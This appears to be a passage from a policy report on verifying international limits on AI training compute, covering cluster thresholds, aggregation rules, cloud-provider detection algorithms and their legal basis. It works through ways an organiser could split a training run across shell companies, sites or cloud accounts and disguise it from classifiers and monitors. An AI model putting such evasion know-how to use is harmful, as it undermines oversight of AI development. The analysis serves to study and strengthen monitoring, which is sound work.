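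MIRI's claim that the new definition "closes the distributed training loophole" is too strong, because the new memory limit raises costs only for runs from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 GB, so they remain legal. Rahman's cheapest set-up for breaking the 10²⁴ FLOP limit is two sites of sixteen H100s each, for $1.6 million, and the memory limit does not affect it. The cheapest set-ups for the two largest runs, GPT-5's total compute and 10²⁶ FLOP, also use H100s.

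Rahman's paper is also inconsistent about the limit. It recommends 1,280 GB, but when it discusses the burden on lawful owners it describes the rule as applying to clusters with 4,000 GB or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips". Seventeen H100s have 1,360 GB, so the chip count fits the lower figure, which the draft agreement also uses. The 4,000 GB figure is probably a mistake, since it is the memory of the 50-A100 site. A limit of 4,000 GB would leave sites of 16 GH200s legal.

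The memory limit should make little difference to most lawful owners. Rahman notes that research workstations, single eight-chip servers with 640 GB, and rendering farms all fall well below it. The rendering farms are exempt only because Rahman proposes counting just high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive kind in data-centre chips, which their graphics cards don't use. The draft agreement refers more broadly to "accelerator memory", which, read literally, could include 54 gaming cards with 24 GB each, even though they have much less computing capacity than 16 H100s. An agreement would need to state which kind of memory counts.

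### How better algorithms lower the safe threshold

If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor g each year, the threshold must fall by the same factor to give the same protection. After t years it would be:

L(t) = 16 / gᵗ

The table applies this to the recent trend of threefold a year and to the 50% a year that Rahman assumes under a working agreement.

| Years after the start | Threshold at threefold a year | Threshold at 50% a year |
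|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.9 |

The threshold would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years at the recent pace, or almost seven years at the slower pace. MIRI's plan for finding chips does not require anyone to register a lone H100, so beyond that point the agreement could no longer rely on counting clusters. Widely owned consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

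If the threshold stayed at 16 instead, then after three years of threefold annual improvement, a single unregistered cluster could do in 27 days what took two years at the start.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would immediately lower the equivalent threshold from 16 H100s to about 2, perhaps with little warning.

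This is the main reason the draft restricts research into better training algorithms, including methods for dispersed training. MIRI's threshold is low enough to be useful and high enough to exempt most owners from registration only while that restriction mostly works. People who oppose the restriction would therefore have to accept either a much lower threshold or an agreement that doesn't last long.

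### Lowering the threshold in stages

When an agreement begins, authorities can't find every cluster at once. In Scher and colleagues' plan, owners must report all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents from the first day, but authorities locate and start monitoring them in stages, beginning with the largest.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time for a cluster of this size to perform 10²⁴ FLOP |
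|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

Each deadline comes at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could finish a banned run, but larger ones could finish much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 chips needs little more than a day, but authorities might not reach it until day 10. One with just under 100 chips could go unmonitored for two years and perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The plan also conflicts with Article V of the draft, which gives governments 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster.

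Scher and colleagues compare staging with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But a slow start gives governments more opportunity to hide chips before the search reaches the smaller sites.

### Who may change the number

The Commerce Department planned to update its threshold figures as technology advanced, and noted that this might limit how many additional companies had to report. That implies the threshold would rise, which would keep the focus on the leading developers. MIRI, by contrast, expected that its threshold would have to fall, or at best stay where it is.

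Under the MIRI draft, a technical body proposes changes to the cluster threshold, based on tests of legally trained models that show what a given amount of computation can now produce. If delay would be a security risk, the body's Director-General can change the threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. The Executive Council must approve any longer change. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

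The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website had a council of 15 countries. If the council could not agree within 24 hours, it decided by majority vote whether the change stayed in force. The United States and China are more likely to sign if each has a veto, since neither could then be outvoted.

The consensus requirement, which Scher and colleagues present as a safeguard against pressure to relax the rules, makes tightening them just as hard. If algorithms keep improving, an unchanged threshold becomes looser in effect, and a government that was secretly dispersing its own chips could refuse to lower it. Review conferences take place only every three years, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, the threshold would need to fall by a factor of 27 before the first one meets. Drafters could instead have the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments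 agreed to hold it.

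## Rules that count separate sites and workloads as one

Keeping 16 chips in each of many buildings helps a cheater only if the threshold applies to each building separately. An *aggregation rule* counts separate holdings together against the threshold, so splitting them makes no legal difference. The rule's drafters must define which chips count together, and an authority must then prove that particular chips meet the definition. US banking law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s.

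### Split deposits in US banking law

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The *Aggregation* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The bank must also add up the cash it knows one person has paid in during a business day. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day $6,000 in an employer's account. A bank that knows of both deposits must file a report.

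This duty depends on what the business knows. In another case, two agents of a licensed business each handled one transaction without knowing about the other's. FinCEN told the business it had to file a report because the business itself knew about both.

A customer who uses two banks can still avoid the rule, since neither bank knows the total. Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making structuring a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from splitting transactions among one or more banks "for the purpose of evading" the reports, even if the money was earned honestly. Attempting to do so, or helping someone else do it, is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000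 in a year.

Prosecutors have to prove that the purpose was to evade the reporting requirement. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because the shop takes in $9,000 a day commits no offence. Someone who deposits $9,500 at each of four banks in one afternoon will have a harder time giving an innocent explanation. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

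Banks add up connected cash deposits made in one day, so a depositor who wants to stay under the threshold has to hide the connection between deposits as well as keep each one small. This approach is harder to apply to chips because a bank sees every deposit, whereas nobody outside the organisation has to see what an owner does with chips after buying them. A rule for computation would also have to cover a much longer period, since a dispersed training run could last two years.

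### Common ownership or control

A rule could add up all the chips that one person or company owns or controls. This would catch an owner who divides chips among several buildings, even if the connections between them are slow. The authority would not need to know what the chips were computing, because purchase records and company registers could be enough.

Owners can get around these rules by splitting their activity among several companies. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can reject that presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays another's bills. US chip controls are stricter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose *ultimate parent* has its headquarters in China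 or another listed country, wherever the company itself is located. But an ultimate-parent test works only if the authority can find out who the parent is, and it doesn't cover independent owners who cooperate, like the participants in Covenant-72B.

An ownership test would also affect many organisations that aren't hiding anything. A university with an eight-chip server in each of five departments owns 40 H100s, even if those machines never work together. Hospital groups and investors with controlling stakes in several start-ups could have the same problem. The MIRI draft would require owners above its threshold to move their chips to a declared facility, which would be a heavy burden for organisations like these.

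MIRI's definition, which doesn't mention ownership, treats chips as a *networked cluster* if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between the machines totals more than 25 Gbit/s, or if the machines "are networked to perform workloads together".

The text just before this list applies the rule to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, any 17 H100s in the world form a set, so the rule would cover everyone who owns even one H100. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they let small holdings stay where they are, but a treaty would need to remove the ambiguity.

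### Physical proximity

Proximity is the easiest test to apply. An inspector can count the chips in a building, and the owner gains nothing by saying they aren't connected.

The test misses clusters that span several buildings, even very tightly connected ones. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that WhiteFibre had joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of optical fibre, and that customers could use them as a single cluster. A joint-work test would count the two sites as one, and a network-speed test almost certainly would too.

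Proximity can also link unrelated owners. If three small companies each rent space for one eight-H100 server in the same commercial data centre, together they have 24 H100s in one building. MIRI's definition has no exception for separate owners, so all three would be part of a covered cluster, possibly without knowing it. Scher and colleagues also leave open whether two buildings on one campus count as the same place.

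### Network speed

A speed test makes sense if chips can train together only over fast links. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. MIRI adds that 25 Gbit/s is slower than the links normally used between AI servers.

Low-communication training removes the gap that the 25 Gbit/s limit relied on. Rahman's covert sites have 100 Mbit/s connections, 250 times slower than the limit, and the fastest connection Rahman considered, 1 Gbit/s, is 25 times slower. The 2 to 5 Gbit/s links over which Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model would also fall below the limit.

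Lowering the bandwidth limit would not help much, because an organiser can train over an ordinary office internet connection. Any limit low enough to catch the covert sites would also catch most computers on the internet. The test is still useful against a cheater who wants to join small sites by fast fibre and train conventionally, because it forces them to use DiLoCo or a similar, less efficient method.

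The draft defines the bandwidth as a sum over distinct machines, but Scher and colleagues also do not explain which connections belong in the sum. If it includes every site's internet connection, 250 sites at 100 Mbit/s reach a combined 25 Gbit/s. Rahman's run with 625 sites would then be a covered cluster, while the runs with up to 101 sites would not. But 250 unrelated households with powerful gaming computers might also qualify. If the sum includes the fast links between servers inside each site, two ordinary sites would be enough to pass 25 Gbit/s. The sensible reading is probably that the limit applies to the links between one group of machines and another, in which case dispersed sites stay well below it.

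### Joint work on one model

The last part of MIRI's definition covers training split across sites, at least on paper. Sites networked to perform workloads together form one cluster, regardless of their distance, connection speed or owners. Two sites of 16 H100s that exchange a compressed update once an hour therefore count as one cluster of 32 H100s, which is over the limit.

This test covers all the dispersed training that matters, but it is the hardest to apply because an authority has to find out what the machines are doing. It can also cover too much. "Workloads" is not limited to training, so it could include a company that shares customer requests among small offices, or volunteers who lend gaming computers to a protein-folding project. It would certainly cover open training projects. The machines behind Pluralis-8B added up to about 40 H100-equivalents, and under the draft each contributor's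 chips would have to move to a declared facility because they would be counted together with strangers' chips. Limiting the test to training would exclude the office network and the protein project.

### Bans on splitting clusters and moving chips around

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, governments also may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid declaring them or to remove a cluster from coverage. An owner of 500 chips therefore couldn't escape registration by sending them to 32 warehouses before the deadline. The ban applies less clearly to someone who buys chips in lots of 16 from the start, because there was never a larger cluster to break up. A prosecutor might argue that this counts as concealment, but the clause should say so explicitly.

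Owners may keep small holdings outside declared facilities only if they do not combine or network the chips into a covered cluster, use them for banned training, or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Without the ban on rotation, an owner could keep moving chips so that inspectors found either an empty room or no more than 16 chips together.

Much of this depends on motive, as structuring law does. A company can move eight chips from one office to another because a lease has run out, but making the same move to avoid an inspection breaks the agreement. Another clause applies regardless of motive. Governments may not keep chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and must consolidate them if the agreement's technical body asks. This can limit the number of declared sites but has no effect on undeclared ones.

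### How the EU counts training computation

The EU AI Act's threshold applies to a model, so it doesn't depend on which machines count as a cluster. Article 51(2) sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training computation, wherever it took place. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the total. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate the total from the hardware used or from the model's design. Spreading the work over more sites or cloud accounts doesn't lower the estimate under either method.

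Counting cumulatively also prevents a developer from splitting the work over time. The MIRI draft is weaker on this point. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so it adds up work done at different sites, but it sets limits for "any training run" and has no explicit rule for adding successive runs on the same model. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so a developer could claim that a hundred runs just under that size, each continuing from the last, were all legal. Like the EU, the draft should use the word "cumulative" and should probably also count the generation of synthetic data.

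The EU rules have a gap where one company modifies another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company generally becomes responsible for a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is above the threshold, but the addition is 22% of the original. If the two companies are really one, the Commission could treat the work as a single effort, but it would first have to discover the connection. The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, so a secret model of any size could also escape them if nobody sells it in Europe.

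### The US rule on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, US export controls did not generally stop a foreign data centre from renting out chips to a customer who was not allowed to buy them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion. A new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other listed countries. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.

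Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the speed-times-bits measure that the MIRI draft also uses. An H100 has 15,840 TPP, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The rule applies it to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition sets no minimum network speed, so facilities joined by slow digital links can count.

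The rule therefore adds up capacity across sites only if they are linked. Its treatment of affiliated companies is less clear. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tells data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. These provisions determine whose use matters, but they do not obviously add up what several subsidiaries use at unconnected facilities.

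Ten subsidiaries of one Chinese company could each rent 500 H100s from a different provider. Together they would have 5,000 chips, more than six times the threshold, but each provider would stay below it. If the subsidiaries then trained one model together, someone could argue that they had linked the data centres themselves. Each provider might reply that it knew nothing about the others, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the rule aggregates capacity, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

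### One run with 34 shell companies

Suppose an organiser sets up 34 shell companies, each owning one site in its own building with 16 H100s and a 100 Mbit/s connection. The sites train a single model for 740 days. Together they have 544 chips and, at the speed Rahman assumed, perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first five rows of the table use MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the last two use the thresholds in the European and US rules.

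| Test | What the authority counts | Over the threshold? | What it has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, as shown in company registers | 34 holdings of 16 chips | No | – |
| Ownership, traced to the person in control | One holding of 544 chips | Yes, 34 times over | One person controls the companies |
| Physical proximity | 34 buildings with 16 chips | No | – |
| Network speed | 0.1 Gbit/s per site, 3.4 Gbit/s in total | No | – |
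| Joint work | One cluster of 544 chips | Yes, 34 times over | The sites are working together |
| EU cumulative computation | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, if someone places the model on the EU market | The run's total computation |
| US remote access | 8.6 million TPP | No, even if the sites are linked and a Chinese company rents them all | – |

Small changes to the set-up alter some of these results. Putting two sites in the same building creates a cluster of 32 chips, which the proximity test catches. Upgrading every connection to 1 Gbit/s brings the total to 34 Gbit/s, which exceeds MIRI's limit if all the sites' connections are counted together. The US threshold would apply to 48 or more linked sites. An organiser can avoid all of these changes fairly easily, so only the tests based on control and joint work are likely to catch a careful organiser.

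Tracing who controls the sites is probably easier than proving that they work together, because money leaves records. If thirty-four companies each own half a million dollars' worth of chips and have no customers, the authority can look for the source of their funds. But the organiser could pay separate people to own the companies and claim to be only a lender to each. The authority would then have to show who makes the companies' decisions.

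### When the owner of one site denies any link

MIRI concedes that its original definition already banned dispersed training, and that the ban was hard to enforce. The owner of one of the 34 sites can say that its 16 chips are for the company's own experiments, and nothing about the chips disproves this. MIRI's new memory limit does not help prove that any two sites are connected.

An offence modelled on the one against structuring bank deposits would ease the problem somewhat. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone divided the chips to avoid registration, but not that the chips had trained anything. If one person set up 34 companies and each bought exactly 16 chips, that would be strong evidence. The offence could also cover an accountant or chip dealer who knowingly helped. Authorities would still have to find several of the sites or purchases, because a single purchase of 16 chips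 shows no pattern.

An agreement could instead shift the burden of proof. The MIRI draft already does this for motives by presuming that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A similar presumption could treat companies with shared funding, staff or suppliers as one owner until they show that they are independent. This would reverse FinCEN's presumption and burden honest start-ups that share an investor. A lighter version would only require such companies to disclose their holdings, and would reserve compulsory relocation for chips that an authority has shown to be working together.

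Rules could also require buyers to declare who controls them and whether their chips will work with chips elsewhere. The draft already asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so they could ask for this declaration at the time of sale. A false answer would be an offence in itself, even at a site with only 16 chips. An authority would need evidence from inside the company or from an inspection to prove an answer false, but it would have to prove only one link to another site, not reconstruct the whole network.

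These offences would not deter a government that was running the sites itself, because it would not prosecute its own officials. Article V addresses that case by binding the governments directly. If the United States or China could show that the other had split up a cluster to avoid declaring it, the split would be a breach whether or not the chips had trained a model.

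## Detecting a training run split among cloud accounts

An organiser who rents chips leaves records with every cloud provider they use, but those records are hard to connect when a training run is split among different accounts or companies.

Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could add up the parts of a split training run using data that most of them already collect. They report no experiment, so their conclusion depends on whether their assumptions hold.

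### What providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what cloud providers know about each *workload*, a computing job that a customer submits. Seferis and Fist start from the same list.

| Information | Do providers have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips requested and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most FLOP the workload can have performed |
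| Bandwidth between servers, data traffic in and out | Yes, for monitoring equipment | Whether the chips could train together, and whether the workload exchanges data with the outside |
| Electricity use | Yes | How hard the chips are working |
| Utilisation of each chip and its memory | Some providers | Whether the work resembles training |
| Customer's name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, though customers can give false details | Whom to question |
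| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the customer is making |

The hours are the most useful entry because providers can convert them into FLOP, as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). At its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes 28 million H100-hours. This calculation overestimates the computing most customers do, since chips in large training runs often reach less than half their rated speed, but an overestimate makes a provider less likely to miss a run.

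Heim and colleagues judged that providers could count FLOP and probably recognise large training runs. Providers could not check finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, without reading the customer's files. *Confidential computing*, in which hardware keeps data encrypted even while chips process it, may eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

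### Seferis and Fist's two algorithms

The first algorithm sorts workloads:

1. If the customer declares that a workload is training, the provider labels it "training".
2. Otherwise the provider works out the workload's total FLOP, its average FLOP/s, and the bandwidth between its servers.
3. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none does, it is "non-training".

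With a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total FLOP for initial screening, so that pieces of a larger run still attract attention. They would set the threshold for computing speed low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the rated speed of about 1,100 H100s.

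The second algorithm examines one customer at a time:

1. It collects all the customer's workloads that might be training within some period.
2. It adds up the FLOP of workloads that ran one after another.
3. It adds up the FLOP of workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
4. It adds up mixtures of the two.
5. If any total reaches the legal limit, or any combined rate reaches the rate threshold, it flags the customer for inspection.

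The algorithm repeats this for every period between the start of the customer's first workload and the end of the last.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can't evade the first algorithm by disguising a training run, because the customer can add fake activity but can't remove computation that the training needs. This holds for the total amount and rate of computation, but less well for bandwidth, which low-communication training reduces.

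The second algorithm also has three problems that would need fixing before anyone could use it. Its list of workloads includes only those running or already submitted, so it would miss a sequence of jobs if the customer submitted each one after the last had finished. Providers would have to keep old records and include them. The algorithm also checks every combination of workloads, and a customer with 40 workloads has about a trillion combinations. Finally, it leaves out everything labelled "non-training". Egan and Heim proposed keeping a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. This total would avoid all three problems but would count a great deal of innocent work.

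### Ten workloads of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose an organiser wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 months, the longest Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on a model. At rated speed, this takes about 2,100 H100s. The organiser divides the run into ten workloads of 10²⁵ FLOP each. If the workloads run one after another, each uses all 2,100 chips for 55 days and starts from the partly trained model the previous one produced. If they run side by side, each uses 210 chips for 550 days and exchanges updates with the others.

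Each workload uses ten times the first algorithm's threshold for total FLOP, so that algorithm cannot classify any of them as "non-training". The second algorithm's result depends on who holds the accounts.

| Arrangement | One customer holds all ten accounts | Ten customers hold one each |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | Flagged: the total is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the rate of 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is above the threshold from the first workload | Flagged: each customer exceeds the rate threshold |
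| Side by side | Flagged if the workloads exchange more than D: the total is 10²⁶ FLOP | Not flagged: each customer has a total of 10²⁵ FLOP and a rate of 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

One customer with accounts at ten providers falls in the middle column only if the providers share reports and recognise that the accounts belong to the same customer. With ten customers, the method still catches the sequential run because each customer has to rent a large cluster. It misses the parallel run because it doesn't compare workloads across customers.

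An authority could add up the computing used by all of a cloud provider's customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating all the workloads at a provider. But this would flag every large provider. A data centre with 15,000 Nvidia B200s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks at rated speed, mostly for unrelated customers. The authority therefore needs evidence that particular customers are connected, such as a common owner or data passing between them.

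For workloads that run one after another, that data may be a single file containing the partly trained model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes security hardware that would log the FLOP used to produce each result, along with the size and digital fingerprint of any data brought in from outside. A workload that began from someone else's partly trained model would have a large import in its log. No such chips are in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely enough.

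### How much data must pass between workloads

The parallel test depends on the value of D, which Seferis and Fist would estimate by multiplying the size of a frontier model by its number of training steps, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. They knew of experiments that had cut communication about 500-fold, and they thought even a 1,000-fold cut would leave enough traffic to detect.

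Covenant-72B has since reduced traffic further, by a factor of about 4,400, by exchanging updates between sites only every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. Seferis and Fist's formula gives 48 petabytes for a run of that size (72 billion parameters × 4 bytes × 165,000 steps). Reducing this a thousandfold would set D at 48 terabytes, and the test would miss this run because any two of the sites exchanged only about 22 terabytes in total. The test would work with a ten-thousandfold reduction, but it would raise more false alarms, and someone would still have to be able to recognise the exchanges in the traffic.

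Seferis and Fist say their method would fail only if sites could train together while exchanging almost no data. What counts as "almost no data" depends on the value they chose for D, so an authority would have to revise D as compression improves.

### Telling training from other work

When Ansari reviewed the evidence in April 2026, classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to deceive them. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded basic readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, without looking at any code or data. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training.

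They then tried 20 families of disguise. Accuracy averaged about 95% on disguises new to the classifier, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. These results are encouraging for the first of Seferis and Fist's algorithms, which only has to identify workloads that might be training. But the runs lasted less than three minutes on average and used at most eight chips, and a correct label does not show that a workload belongs to a larger run.

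A 3% false alarm rate would also lead to many inspections, since a provider with 10,000 ordinary workloads would flag about 300 of them. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect to deal with only a few providers and a few companies rich enough to train frontier models.

### How many providers and customers the method would cover

That expectation comes from the assumption that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues named nine leading providers in 2024: Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Google. The market has since spread beyond them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of its B200s, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres.

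The precise number matters, contrary to what Seferis and Fist say, because a provider can host one part of a run without being able to host all of it. In the parallel example, each provider needs 210 H100s, so an authority would have to receive reports from every company that rents out clusters of that size.

The problem gets worse as the legal limit falls. The table shows Seferis and Fist's rate threshold scaled to three legal limits, using the same three-year rule and rated chip speeds.

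| Legal limit on a training run | Rate threshold | Chips needed to reach the limit in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California, rescinded US order) | 1,100 H100s | 2,100 H100s |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 110 | 210 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 11 | 21 |

At the MIRI draft's limit, the algorithm would flag for inspection any customer who rented two eight-chip servers, even for an afternoon. The method suits the higher limits, which few customers approach. A treaty with a low limit would need another way to choose whom to inspect.

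The assumption about time is safer because the rate threshold already allows for three years. Eighteen months may be too short if an agreement has slowed progress, and Rahman's covert runs last 740 days. But a 740-day run using 10²⁶ FLOP would still exceed the threshold by almost half if one customer held all the accounts.

### Checking who the customer is

Splitting a run makes each workload smaller but does not change who is behind it. According to Ansari, a game-theoretic study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, observed that identity checks don't depend on compute thresholds, because they use information about the customer's identity and intentions. A small customer can therefore still arouse suspicion. The study also proposed looking at the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic of neural networks, because splitting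 a run should not hide it. That share can help separate AI from other computing, but it probably does little to identify training, because models perform the same arithmetic when they answer questions.

The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and tried to identify each account's real owners. According to Lawfare, the rule would also have covered resellers, who buy cloud services in bulk and sell them on. Providers would have reported large training runs by foreigners when they learned of them, including the expected computation and the start and end dates. If the ten customers in the example were shell companies, the ownership data might connect them, and similar training dates would be another clue.

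The reporting requirement rested on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access to chips. If the department used that authority, providers would have to verify both buyers and end users. Like the 2024 proposal, the bill is aimed at foreign access, so neither would do much about an American company splitting a run within the United States. Heim and colleagues wanted identity checks to cover domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing.

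Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* objects that identity checks would be enormously expensive, since about 2.3 billion people use personal cloud services, and might conflict with European privacy law. The cost objection is weak if checks apply only to large rentals of AI chips, because most people rent none. But that threshold would also miss the small accounts an organiser might split a run among. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* proposes that providers report twice a year how much computing they have contracted to each region, including use below the threshold. This would reveal an unusual rise in small rentals without identifying every customer.

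### Sharing reports between companies and countries

Seferis and Fist's proposal requires providers to report large workloads to one another or to a central authority. They suggest replacing names with customer identifiers to protect privacy, but reports can be matched only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer. Otherwise, one organiser using ten providers would look to the authority like ten unrelated customers. Heim and colleagues call for providers to report in a standard form for the same reason.

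Seferis and Fist consider politics the main obstacle, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Three of the nine companies that Heim and colleagues named are Chinese, and the dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026 does not include sharing cloud records. An organiser could split a run evenly between the United States and China, so that each government would see only half of it. Heim and colleagues also warned that developers might move their work to countries with looser rules.

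Shared reports are of little use if the provider itself is cheating, perhaps on its government's orders. An outside authority would need measurements that do not come from the provider. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated an electricity meter at a data centre and caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked. It often hid training for five minutes at a time, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small training experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. A meter like this could expose a false report of no training at a declared data centre, but it could not identify other data centres working on the same model.

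### What American privacy law allows

Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that US law probably permits collecting most of the data that Seferis and Fist's algorithms need. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches but gives much less protection to information they hand over to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this principle to the phone numbers a person dials, which it distinguished from the conversation itself. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs, computing purchases and payment details like dialled numbers, and a customer's encrypted files like the conversation.

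The legal risk rises when a government orders providers to look for more. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a company that searches its customers' data for its own business reasons, but it does apply to one that searches mainly to help the government, because that company is acting as the government's agent. Courts have accepted that firms such as Facebook have their own reasons for finding images of child abuse. Cloud companies could not easily make the same argument about their customers' AI models, because there is no public sign that they have inspected those models before.

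The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal required providers to report only the training runs they knew about. Seferis and Fist ask providers to actively classify workloads. Lu's reasoning makes this approach easier to challenge, although the classification uses technical measurements rather than the customer's files.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials may, without a warrant, open material that software has flagged but no employee has examined. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have ruled that officials went too far in doing so, while the Fifth and Sixth have allowed it. An authority that wanted to read a customer's code because an algorithm had flagged the account would be wise to get a warrant first.

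Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that decrypts customers' data would be unconstitutional, because code is a form of speech and the government may not compel speech. A law that made providers judge whether a model could help with malicious activity would ask them for an opinion, and courts might strike it down for that reason. A purely factual report, such as one stating that a customer used 28 million H100-hours between two dates, is much safer because it requires no such judgement.

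## Monitoring the network between small sites

An organiser who owns the chips leaves no usage records with a cloud provider. But the sites still have to exchange updates over networks that other companies run. Rahman doubts that an authority could detect covert training from this traffic, while Seferis and Fist expect dispersed training to be visible in it. Much of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions about where the chips are.

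### What an internet provider can see

An internet provider can see how much data a site sends, when, and to which addresses. It can't read the data itself, because nearly all internet traffic is now encrypted.

The survey *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) covers federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model and send updates to a server, much as DiLoCo's sites do. Even when the updates are encrypted, their size and timing can show which devices are active, and single transmissions are easiest to pick out on networks that carry little other traffic. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attack that infers from such traffic which model design the devices are training. In both cases, the observer is already watching a network that trains models, but an authority looking for covert sites would not know which connections to watch.

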